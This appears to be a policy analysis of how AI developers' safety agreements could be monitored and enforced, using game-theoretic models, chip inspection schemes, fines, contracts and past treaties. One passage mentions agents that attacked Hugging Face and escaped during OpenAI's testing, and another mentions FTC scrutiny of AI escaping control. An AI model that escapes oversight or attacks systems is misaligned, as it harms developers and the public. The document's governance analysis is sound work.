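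Published reviews have also been slow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing so far to a common inspection, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May. A developer that started cheating on the first day would have had three months before its rivals read about it, which could be its entire lead. Embedded evaluators could warn the other members much sooner, but only if the agreement let them do so before the company had reviewed a draft. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

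### Who hires the evaluator

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Other evaluators charge. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

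The conflict of interest matters more in an agreement than in a voluntary review. If C chooses and pays its own evaluator, A and B must trust a firm that wants C to hire it again. If A and B paid instead, C might suspect the evaluator of working for them. A common fund that assigned evaluators to developers would be more neutral. As with compensation, every member would prefer the others to pay, so contributions would have to be a condition of membership.

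An equal fee would fall hardest on C, which gains least from the agreement. Suppose monitoring costs 3 per period in total. If each developer pays 1, C loses its whole gain. If they pay in proportion to their gains of 6, 6 and 1, A and B pay about 1.38 each, C pays about 0.23, and each keeps about 77% of its gain. With proportional fees, however, C can lower its fee by understating its gain. Fees based on revenue or on the number of chips are easier to check, but they may charge a large developer more than it gains.

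### Inspecting chips and data centres

Outsiders can also check the hardware. AI chips come from a limited number of factories, so inspectors could register them when they are made, track them to data centres and count them there. Gan describes one such scheme, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause in 2035, which leaves them six years to build the inspection system. Developers that wanted to pause in 2026 would have to start with declarations and company records.

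Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This processor could prove claims about what the chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules.

Inspectors would have to check that nobody had altered these devices during manufacture. If they take apart a random sample that includes each device with probability *p*, they catch at least one of *n* altered devices with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only a 10% chance of exposing a batch of 100. That may be enough to prevent a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but it would do little against theft,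 because a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

Monitoring would also miss unregistered chips. A developer could make chips without the extra processor or stockpile older ones. Aarne and Petrie would rely partly on national intelligence agencies to look for these chips, as the agencies do for secret nuclear programmes.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the proposal could remain viable even if the security measures raised chip prices by 10% instead of 5%. For a developer that buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 5% comes to $150 million. Because the expense grows with the number of chips, it would burden small developers less than a fixed audit fee would.

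The technology was still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Designers could build on existing open-source security components, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would withstand a determined government. They expect the first versions to be improvised and not fully trusted abroad. Chips already in data centres lack the extra processor, so for years an agreement would need other ways to monitor them.

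### When inspection reveals too much

All these methods show inspectors more than whether a developer is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Their transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating. Their security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, no deal is possible.

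In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal only compliance, no matter how tempting it is to cheat, and detection never has to be certain. The obstacle is therefore that inspections can also expose other secrets kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place at a few large plants, while bomb-making is quick and easy to disguise, and checking for it could mean searching many military bases.

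They find the same trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage, but not armies or aircraft. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The trade-off's effect in these cases can't be cleanly separated from that of other causes, such as mistrust and domestic politics, but the interwar contrast between ships and armies is hard to explain without it.

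The three-developer example shows how leaks can make an agreement impossible. Suppose C has a discount factor of 0.95, and inspections that have a chance *q* of catching a breach in each period also expose secrets worth *Lq* to C. If A and B respond to a discovered breach by ending the agreement for good, C complies only if

0.95*q*(1 − *Lq*) ≥ 0.35.

With no leakage, a *q* of 0.37 is enough. If *L* is 0.5, *q* has to be at least 0.49. If *L* is 1, the left side never exceeds 0.24, so no amount of inspection will work. More inspection makes C more likely to get caught but also reduces what C would lose if the agreement ended. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger is instead that the inspecting state will exploit what it learns. Both problems could arise among developers.

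Gan's model accounts for the expense of monitoring but not the secrets it reveals, while Coe and Vaynman's accounts for the secrets but treats the expense as negligible. A real agreement would involve both, so each model understates the burden of monitoring.

The trade-off is severe for AI developers when inspectors need to see research, because the logs that show whether a job improves capabilities also show how it does so. Counting chips, like counting warships, reveals less. A limit on the number of chips in a training cluster would therefore be easier to inspect than a limit on research methods, but it would miss progress that came from better methods.

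A third party or a device, rather than a rival, could inspect a developer's secrets. METR doesn't sell AI models, so Anthropic risks less by giving it access than by giving OpenAI access. The processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could report that a training run had followed the rules without disclosing the code. A and B would then have to trust the evaluator or the device, and a suspicious government may not. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply one of two processors that have to agree, or each build the casings for the other's chips.

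Better technology won't necessarily resolve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring, so they don't always make arms control easier. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. If the winner of an AI race could expect a lasting monopoly, rivals would have less reason to accept equal vulnerability, and a leaked secret could be worth far more.

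### Mistaken punishment

Gan assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent party, as do Coe and Vaynman. In practice, the evidence may be ambiguous. A developer that suddenly releases a much better model may have broken a pacing agreement or found a better training method through permitted research. Higher electricity use at a data centre could come from a secret training run or from serving more customers.

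*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others sell, so a low price may mean that a firm has exceeded its share or just that demand is weak. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a certain level. If it falls below that level, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everyone knows it, but the firms still have to punish one another after a low price because cheating would be profitable if they blamed low prices on weak demand.

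The same rule can be applied to the three developers. Let *f* be the chance of an alarm in a period when all of them comply, and *q* the chance when C breaches. After an alarm, they all stop the safety practice for *T* periods and then resume. C complies if

δ(1 − δᵀ)(*q* − 8*f*) ≥ 7(1 − δ).

No punishment will therefore deter C, however long it lasts or however patient C is, unless the alarm is more than eight times as likely when C breaches as when it complies. For A and B, which gain more from the agreement, the alarm only has to be more than one and a third times as likely. The table shows the effect of false alarms when the discount factor is 0.99.

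| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a breach | Shortest punishment that deters C | Value lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10 periods | 0 |
| 5% | 80% | 20 periods | 47% |
| 10% | 80% | None is long enough | – |

With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developers lose almost half the value of their agreement even though nobody breaks it. They also suspend the safety practice during each punishment, which exposes the public to more risk.

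Investigating before punishing can reduce the damage from false alarms. Suppose the developers respond only if two independent checks, each with the error rates in the middle row, both indicate a breach in the same period. The chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25% and the chance of catching a breach to 64%. A punishment of 13 periods is then enough to deter C, and false alarms reduce the agreement's value to the developers by only 3%. The second check costs extra money, and it helps this much only if it relies on different evidence. Two evaluators who read the same ambiguous logs would probably make the same mistake, but an inspector who counted the chips might not.

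## How breaches are punished

When members conclude that a developer has broken its promise, they can resume racing, shut the offender out of shared benefits, publicise the breach, enforce a contract or ask a government to act. A punishment deters a developer only if the developer would lose more from it than it would gain from the breach, and if the others can be expected to carry it out. Some punishments also make AI more dangerous, which defeats the purpose of a safety agreement.

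### The threat to resume racing

If one developer breaks a pacing agreement, the others can stop pacing too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when self-interested firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. The threat of a renewed race is central to their answer.

In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, permanently ending both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster occurs, may rise as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

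Firm *i*'s profit is e^(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where *A*ᵢ is its own capability, *A*ⱼ is its rival's, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. In this model, pacing means that both advance at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold.

Suppose the hazard is λ everywhere above the threshold, and let *r* be the discount rate, which is higher for less patient firms. If both firms start at the threshold and race forever, each expects 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times its initial profit. If both pace, each expects 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its initial profit. Slowing down together costs each firm growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) and removes the hazard λ. Both therefore prefer pacing if

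λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A higher cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down alone. Suppose it is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. While it leads, the most advanced model is its own, so it controls how far that model is above the threshold and can avoid the hazard by slowing down. But it loses growth of (1 − *g*)α, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. It slows down if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

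When the hazard varies with the distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the varying hazard. If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows an example from each of the three regions, with *r* = 3 and payoffs as multiples of initial profit.

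| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.476 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 0.465 | 0.476 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.476 | Pacing only |

A hazard of 0.1 means about a 10% chance of disaster in the time two racing firms would take to each multiply their profits by 2.7, and a hazard of 0.2 means about an 18% chance. These cutoffs are fairly low because safety research is advancing at 90% of racing speed, so firms give up little by pacing. If it advanced at only half of racing speed, the cutoffs would be 0.5 and 1, or chances of about 39% and 63%.

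In the middle region, the threat of racing can sustain restraint. Each firm paces as long as the other does, but if either speeds up, both race forever. Because the rival responds immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no lead, and its payoff falls from 0.476 to 0.465. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Above the upper cutoff, the threat would not be credible, but the firms don't need it because neither wants to race.

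Racing is also an equilibrium in the middle region, so the firms may never start pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately. Both firms would do better with lasting restraint, but the leader can't bring it about by slowing down on its own.

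The firms may also start too late. Models already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so if safety research is far behind, firms face a long wait at high risk and may prefer to keep racing. Firms that do reach an agreement may not choose the safest one available. In one version of the model, patient firms whose profits grow quickly can do better by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing along it.

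Punishing a breach is dangerous because it means racing. If one firm breaks the agreement and the other responds as promised, the gap between capabilities and safety grows for as long as they race, and the public bears the risk too. This never happens in the model's pacing equilibrium, because neither firm cheats or mistakes the other's honest progress for cheating. If false alarms were possible, developers would sometimes start racing when nobody had broken the agreement.

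### When rivals see a new model late

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag *L* between developing a model internally and deploying it, which is when the rival sees it. With this lag, a firm that starts racing has time *L* before its rival responds. It builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in that time and keeps it, because both firms race from then on.

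With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*,

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. The first term is the profit before the rival responds and the second is the profit afterwards. Pacing can last only if this is no more than the payoff from pacing. The table shows the longest lag that meets this condition, using the same numbers as before, and how much a racing firm's own progress would raise its profit during the lag.

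| Hazard | Longest lag | Profit growth during the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.11 | 24% |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 92% |
| 0.18 | 0.76 | 353% |
| 0.20 | Any | – |

At a hazard of 0.15, pacing fails if a firm can nearly double its profit before anyone notices. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Gan's monitoring bounds also imply that cheating becomes harder to deter as the time available to respond shrinks.

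In this version, only deployed models can cause a disaster, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped while OpenAI was still testing them. If hidden models are dangerous too, cheating is less attractive because the cheating developer faces the risk sooner, but everyone else bears that risk without knowing about it.

A developer that can't restart after stopping can't threaten to restart if a rival breaches the agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, treats stopping as permanent. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms can't monitor each other perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

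### If one firm gains more from racing

The two firms in the main model have the same profit function and make no payments to each other. Development has no direct cost, so the only burden is slowing down, which falls on both firms equally. For one result, Fudenberg and Koh allow the profit functions to differ. They show that when the hazard is low enough for the threat of racing to be credible, permanent pacing is possible only if each firm prefers it to a race.

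Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and firm A has the same numbers as before, but firm C gains more from its own progress, with an α of 3. C's lower cutoff is 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2, which is above the hazard, so C would rather race even if A races too. A's threat to race therefore can't deter C.

The same formulas can be used to work out whether A could pay C to slow down, although the model does not include such payments. Pacing raises A's payoff by 0.011 times its initial profit and lowers C's by 0.036 times its own. If value passes freely between them, A can cover C's loss only if its initial profit is at least 3.3 times C's. The model is therefore little help in estimating the costs of audits and safety staff or deciding which developers should pay them, but it suggests how large the payments might have to be.

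When one of two firms races, the other no longer benefits from pacing, which makes the threat to punish a breach credible. In the three-developer example, each developer's safety practice helps everyone whether or not the others adopt it, so one developer's breach does not remove the benefit of the others' practices.

### Threats the others would not carry out

In the three-developer example, A and B could threaten to stop the practice if C leaves, which would give C 0 instead of 8. But A and B would each lose 2 by carrying out the threat, so C has little reason to believe it.

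If the developers expect to deal with one another many times, Ali and Liu's scapegoat scheme could make the threat more credible, because A would be punished for resuming the practice with B. But this works only if everyone expects A and B to follow the scheme, and a pair that had just lost its partner might agree to carry on with the practice instead.

A punishment can also fail because all the parties, including the offender, would gain by cancelling it. Economists call this renegotiation. Suppose A breaches for one period and gets 8 instead of 6. If the punishment is to end the agreement forever, all three would then get 0, so they would all gain by forgiving A and returning to payoffs of 6, 6 and 1. A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties have no such reason to abandon it together.

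A fine can meet this condition. Suppose A has to resume the practice and pay B and C a total of 2.3 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, that payment costs A 2.07 at the time of the breach, slightly more than the 2 it gains. A would pay, because B and C would otherwise stop the practice and A would lose 6 in every period. B and C would not want to waive the fine, because they receive it. Unlike ending the agreement, the fine also keeps the safety practice going.

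C would refuse to pay any such fine, because it could leave and get 8 while A and B carried on. Kyoto Protocol members could also avoid a penalty by leaving. A country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and in 2011 it announced it was leaving the protocol.

### Waiting until enough members join

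A minimum-participation clause delays an agreement until a certain number or share of parties has joined. In a stag hunt, this protects early signatories from having to comply alone, which lost a developer 3 in the earlier two-developer version. If neither developer has to comply until both have signed, the first to sign loses nothing by doing so, and each will sign if it prefers mutual compliance to no agreement.

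The clause does less to deter free-riding. If C refuses to join, A and B can sign a new agreement without C and still gain, so the clause fails, just as a rule that ends the agreement if anyone leaves would. The threat to abandon the whole agreement is even less credible in Barrett's ten-country example, where if nine countries have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine get 16,600 each by going ahead and 3,800 each by giving up.

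The requirement is more credible if the practice costs so much that a smaller group would lose by going ahead. For example, if it cost A and B 9 each, each would have a net loss of 1 without C, and C would know that its refusal would end the agreement.

A high threshold also gives the last parties to join more bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the protocol could not meet that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russian membership of the World Trade Organization. A pacing agreement that required nearly all the most advanced developers to join would give the last one a similar chance to demand concessions.

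### Withholding a separate benefit

A and B can make leaving less attractive by tying the safety practice to another benefit that C wants. If C gets a benefit worth 7 in every period and loses it by leaving, it gets 1 + 7 = 8 inside the agreement and 8 outside. C is then indifferent, and any benefit above 7 gives it a clear reason to stay. Paying C 7 in cash would cost A and B 7, but giving it access to a shared testing facility that it values equally may cost them much less.

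The benefit has to be larger if C can cheat secretly and keep its access. Let the benefit be *b*, and suppose A and B take *k* periods to discover the breach. They then exclude C permanently but continue the practice themselves. C complies only if

δᵏ*b* ≥ 7.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the separate benefit *b* must be at least 7.8 if discovering a breach takes one period and 10.7 if it takes four. This benefit can also make a fine enforceable. If *b* is 10, C gets 11 per period by complying and 8 by leaving, so it would rather pay a one-off fine of 8 than lose its place.

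Exclusion is most credible when A and B gain something from it. If they run a computing pool and C mainly borrows chips, excluding C leaves more for them. If C instead pays them a profitable fee for access, excluding C would lose them the fee, so they might keep selling to C after it left, and C would lose nothing. Losing access to a facility worth 10 is also a weak punishment if C can get most of that value from another supplier.

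Some exclusions would make AI less safe. If A and B stop sharing a method for detecting deceptive models with C, C's models become more dangerous, which may harm everyone. Withholding chips for ordinary product development is a better choice, because it slows C down. But a joint refusal to supply a rival may break antitrust law, so developers would need legal advice before threatening it.

### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

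The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. The protocol later restricted imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators. Outsiders could avoid the bans by showing that they met the protocol's limits, so the bans penalized failure to control the chemicals.

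Members had their own reasons to carry out this threat. The import ban protected their companies from foreign producers that could still make the banned chemicals cheaply. It also discouraged companies from moving factories abroad, which would have undermined the members' own cuts. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank, so the penalty for staying out grew. In Barrett's emissions model, by contrast, the punishment grew too slowly to keep a large treaty together.

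In 1995 Russia warned that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. The treaty's parties limited where Russia could export CFCs and tied financial help to its progress. Russia stopped producing them at the end of 2000, about five years late, but it stayed in the treaty.

Governments could try something similar with AI chips by allowing exports only to countries that joined a pacing treaty. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so a ban could hurt an outsider badly. But the ban would also cost those companies sales, whereas the Montreal measures protected members' producers. The ban would matter less over time if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips, because more developers could then break an agreement and fewer of them would have to import chips in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call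 the amount of computing at which a policy stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point".

### Publicity and contracts

Publicity is the easiest punishment to impose. Rivals will gladly tell customers that C broke its promise, and evaluators can publish evidence that customers are more likely to believe than a rival's word. Publicity hurts C only if customers, employees or investors care about the breach. A business choosing between two similar models may prefer the one from the more trustworthy company, but it may overlook a broken safety promise if C's model is much better, so C is most likely to get away with a breach that has put it ahead.

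Bad publicity and legal liability also give developers reasons to hide accidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. An agreement could similarly punish concealing an accident more severely than the accident itself.

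A contract can make the punishment more certain. The developers could each pay a deposit to an independent agent, who would hand C's money to A and B if C broke the agreement. The agent already has the money, so nobody has to persuade C to pay. If C gains 7 from a breach and evaluators have a 40% chance of catching it, the deposit has to be at least 7/0.4 = 17.5 to deter C. However, C can still refuse to join the agreement.

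Deposits also cost more for a developer that is short of cash. If C could earn 5% more per period by investing the money elsewhere, a deposit of 20 would cost it 1 per period, which is its entire gain from the agreement. A and B would each give up only a sixth of their gains.

US courts may refuse to enforce such a large penalty. They generally uphold a sum agreed in advance if it reasonably estimates the harm from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. C's breach harms A and B by 4 each, 8 in total, but deterring C requires a penalty of 17.5. The gap arises because monitoring is imperfect, and a developer that expects to escape punishment more than half the time needs a larger threat to deter it. Better evidence would allow a smaller deposit, which would be easier to defend in court. The contract would also have to comply with antitrust law, which is doubtful if it limits output.

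### Audits and fines required by law

A government can require an audit whether or not a developer wants one. A Just Security article on a US executive order on AI and cybersecurity argues that a voluntary regime can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". C is such a developer. Under a legal requirement, C also could no longer leave the agreement and get 8, at least if it wants to keep doing business in the country.

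The law has to provide a penalty as well. The US committee that reviews foreign investments (CFIUS) can impose security conditions on companies. By law, its agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to a former CFIUS staff member in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In 2024, CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaching such an agreement. The White House Accord, by contrast, doesn't legally compel its signatories to do anything.

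In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But its statement named no penalties and no way to enforce the requirement, according to Aydogan (2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

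Existing fines may be too small to deter a large developer. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its stricter duties. If a breach is worth $1 billion to a developer and regulators have a 25% chance of catching it, the fine would have to be $4 billion to remove the incentive. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is still too little in this example.

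The EU can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order can deter a developer that would treat a fine as a business expense, because it takes away the revenue that made the breach worthwhile. It also reduces the danger directly if nobody has already copied the model's weights.

A voluntary commitment can become easier to enforce when it is tied to a law. Most of the leading developers other than Meta agreed in 2025 to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. thezvi notes in *The Week in AI Governance* that this introduced an enforcement mechanism. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the act.

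### Holding companies to public promises

US regulators can sometimes punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test all its models before release and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived them.

A developer that breaks a safety promise may face only a mild penalty the first time. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek court orders and restitution for consumers, but it can seek civil penalties only in some cases. Companies often settle by accepting an order that governs their future conduct, and violating that order can be much more expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

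The FTC can also obtain evidence that other developers can't. A company that defies a court order to comply with an FTC subpoena risks penalties for contempt (FTC, 2025). In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The agency will probably examine harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

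Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). They want civil penalties and court orders. One demand would restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The allegations have not been proven in court. The cases mainly concern harm to users, especially children, but they show that states will use consumer law to seek limits on development.

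A rival can sometimes sue directly for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark and advertising law. If C advertised that it followed the common safety practice while secretly ignoring it, A and B might have a claim. They would have to show that the statement was false and harmed them commercially.

All these cases require a promise specific enough for a court to tell whether it was broken. A court can decide whether a company admitted an auditor by a certain date, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had acted responsibly. The threat of legal action may therefore lead developers to make vaguer promises or none at all. An agreement that requires members to publish the same precise commitment would prevent this, as long as a developer like C still wanted to join.

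Governments also choose which cases to bring. In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI enforcement. The task force's aims include preserving American leadership in AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A department with that aim may hesitate to punish a leading developer for moving too fast. A and B can't make the department act, so they can't promise C that a breach will lead to a penalty.

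### Whether states have to enforce agreements

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company can't credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", as quoted in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

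Fudenberg and Koh's result shows that the first claim is too strong. Two firms can keep each other in check if the danger to their own profits is high enough, if they see each other's progress quickly, and if each prefers pacing to racing. Developers could meet the second condition largely on their own, by admitting evaluators and letting them report to rivals. They have much less control over the other two.

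The firms in the model also ignore harm to everyone else. At a hazard of 0.05 they race, even if a disaster would harm the public thousands of times more than it harms them. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of that harm. This gives a government a reason to intervene even when neither developer wants an agreement. For a developer like C, which would rather free-ride, the government can make membership compulsory or supply a benefit that the other developers can't.

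*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that state enforcement can also make safety a competitive advantage, if violating an agreement costs more than complying with it. If the winner of the race could gain a decisive advantage, the paper says, enforcement would probably need to be very strong and possibly sensitive to small deviations.

Agreements between governments also have to be self-enforcing, because no higher authority can make the United States or China comply. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the criticism that states would be too tempted to defect from an AI agreement to get ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states that would take action against violators, including countries outside it. The proposal compares this with past interventions against weapons programmes, but concedes that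 its effectiveness is hard to predict. Intervening against a small country would be very different from intervening against a nuclear power, which could retaliate.

A state acting alone may also bind the wrong developers. Suppose that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the law requires one firm to pace while a foreign rival at the same level keeps racing. The rival moves above the safety threshold and creates the same hazard as if both had raced. The domestic firm would lose its position without anyone becoming safer. If the domestic firm were well ahead, the law would delay the hazard, but only until the rival passed the threshold. National law is therefore a good way to enforce an agreement among American developers while they are ahead, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement with China once Chinese developers catch up.

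## How developers' agreements have held up

Most of the safety promises AI developers have made since 2023 are not legally binding. The table lists five of these agreements. None of them has published terms for compensating a company that loses by taking part.

| Agreement | Main promise | Who pays | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Test models, protect them and report on them | Each company | Nobody official | Bad publicity, perhaps a consumer-protection case |
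| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Each company | Outside researchers, from public documents | The same |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation (2025) | Let the other company test released models | Both, mainly in staff time | The two companies | Losing access to the other's models |
| Frontier Model Forum information-sharing (2025) | Warn other members of flaws and threats | The company that gives the warning | Other members, if they find out | Perhaps exclusion |
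| White House Accord (2026) | Set up internal controls and audits | Each company | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board | Bad publicity |

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to look for dangerous capabilities in their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

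In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the material showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team did not count leaks or press reports, so a company got no point for keeping a promise if it had published no evidence of it.

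The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied just as widely between promises.

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
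| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score in the first row to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their models can do. Companies also averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either.

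The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero. Strong security is expensive, so cost may explain the result. Other plausible explanations are that companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret, and that some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly build products on other companies' models.

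The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher (69%) than those that joined in September 2023 (45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. Inflection's score supports this. It was the only one of the first seven outside the forum and scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to have made much difference by itself.

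### Cheap promises and costly ones

Some companies were already doing what they later promised to do. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised external testing. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agreement changed a company's behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

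Even a perfect record is weak evidence of a stable agreement if the promises were easy to keep. Suppose an observer thinks an agreement is equally likely to be strong or weak. Companies keep hard promises 90% of the time under a strong agreement and 10% of the time under a weak one, but they keep easy promises 95% of the time under either. If the observer thinks a promise has an 80% chance of being easy, seeing a company keep it raises the probability of a strong agreement from 50% to only 55%. If the observer knows the promise is hard, the probability rises to 90%.

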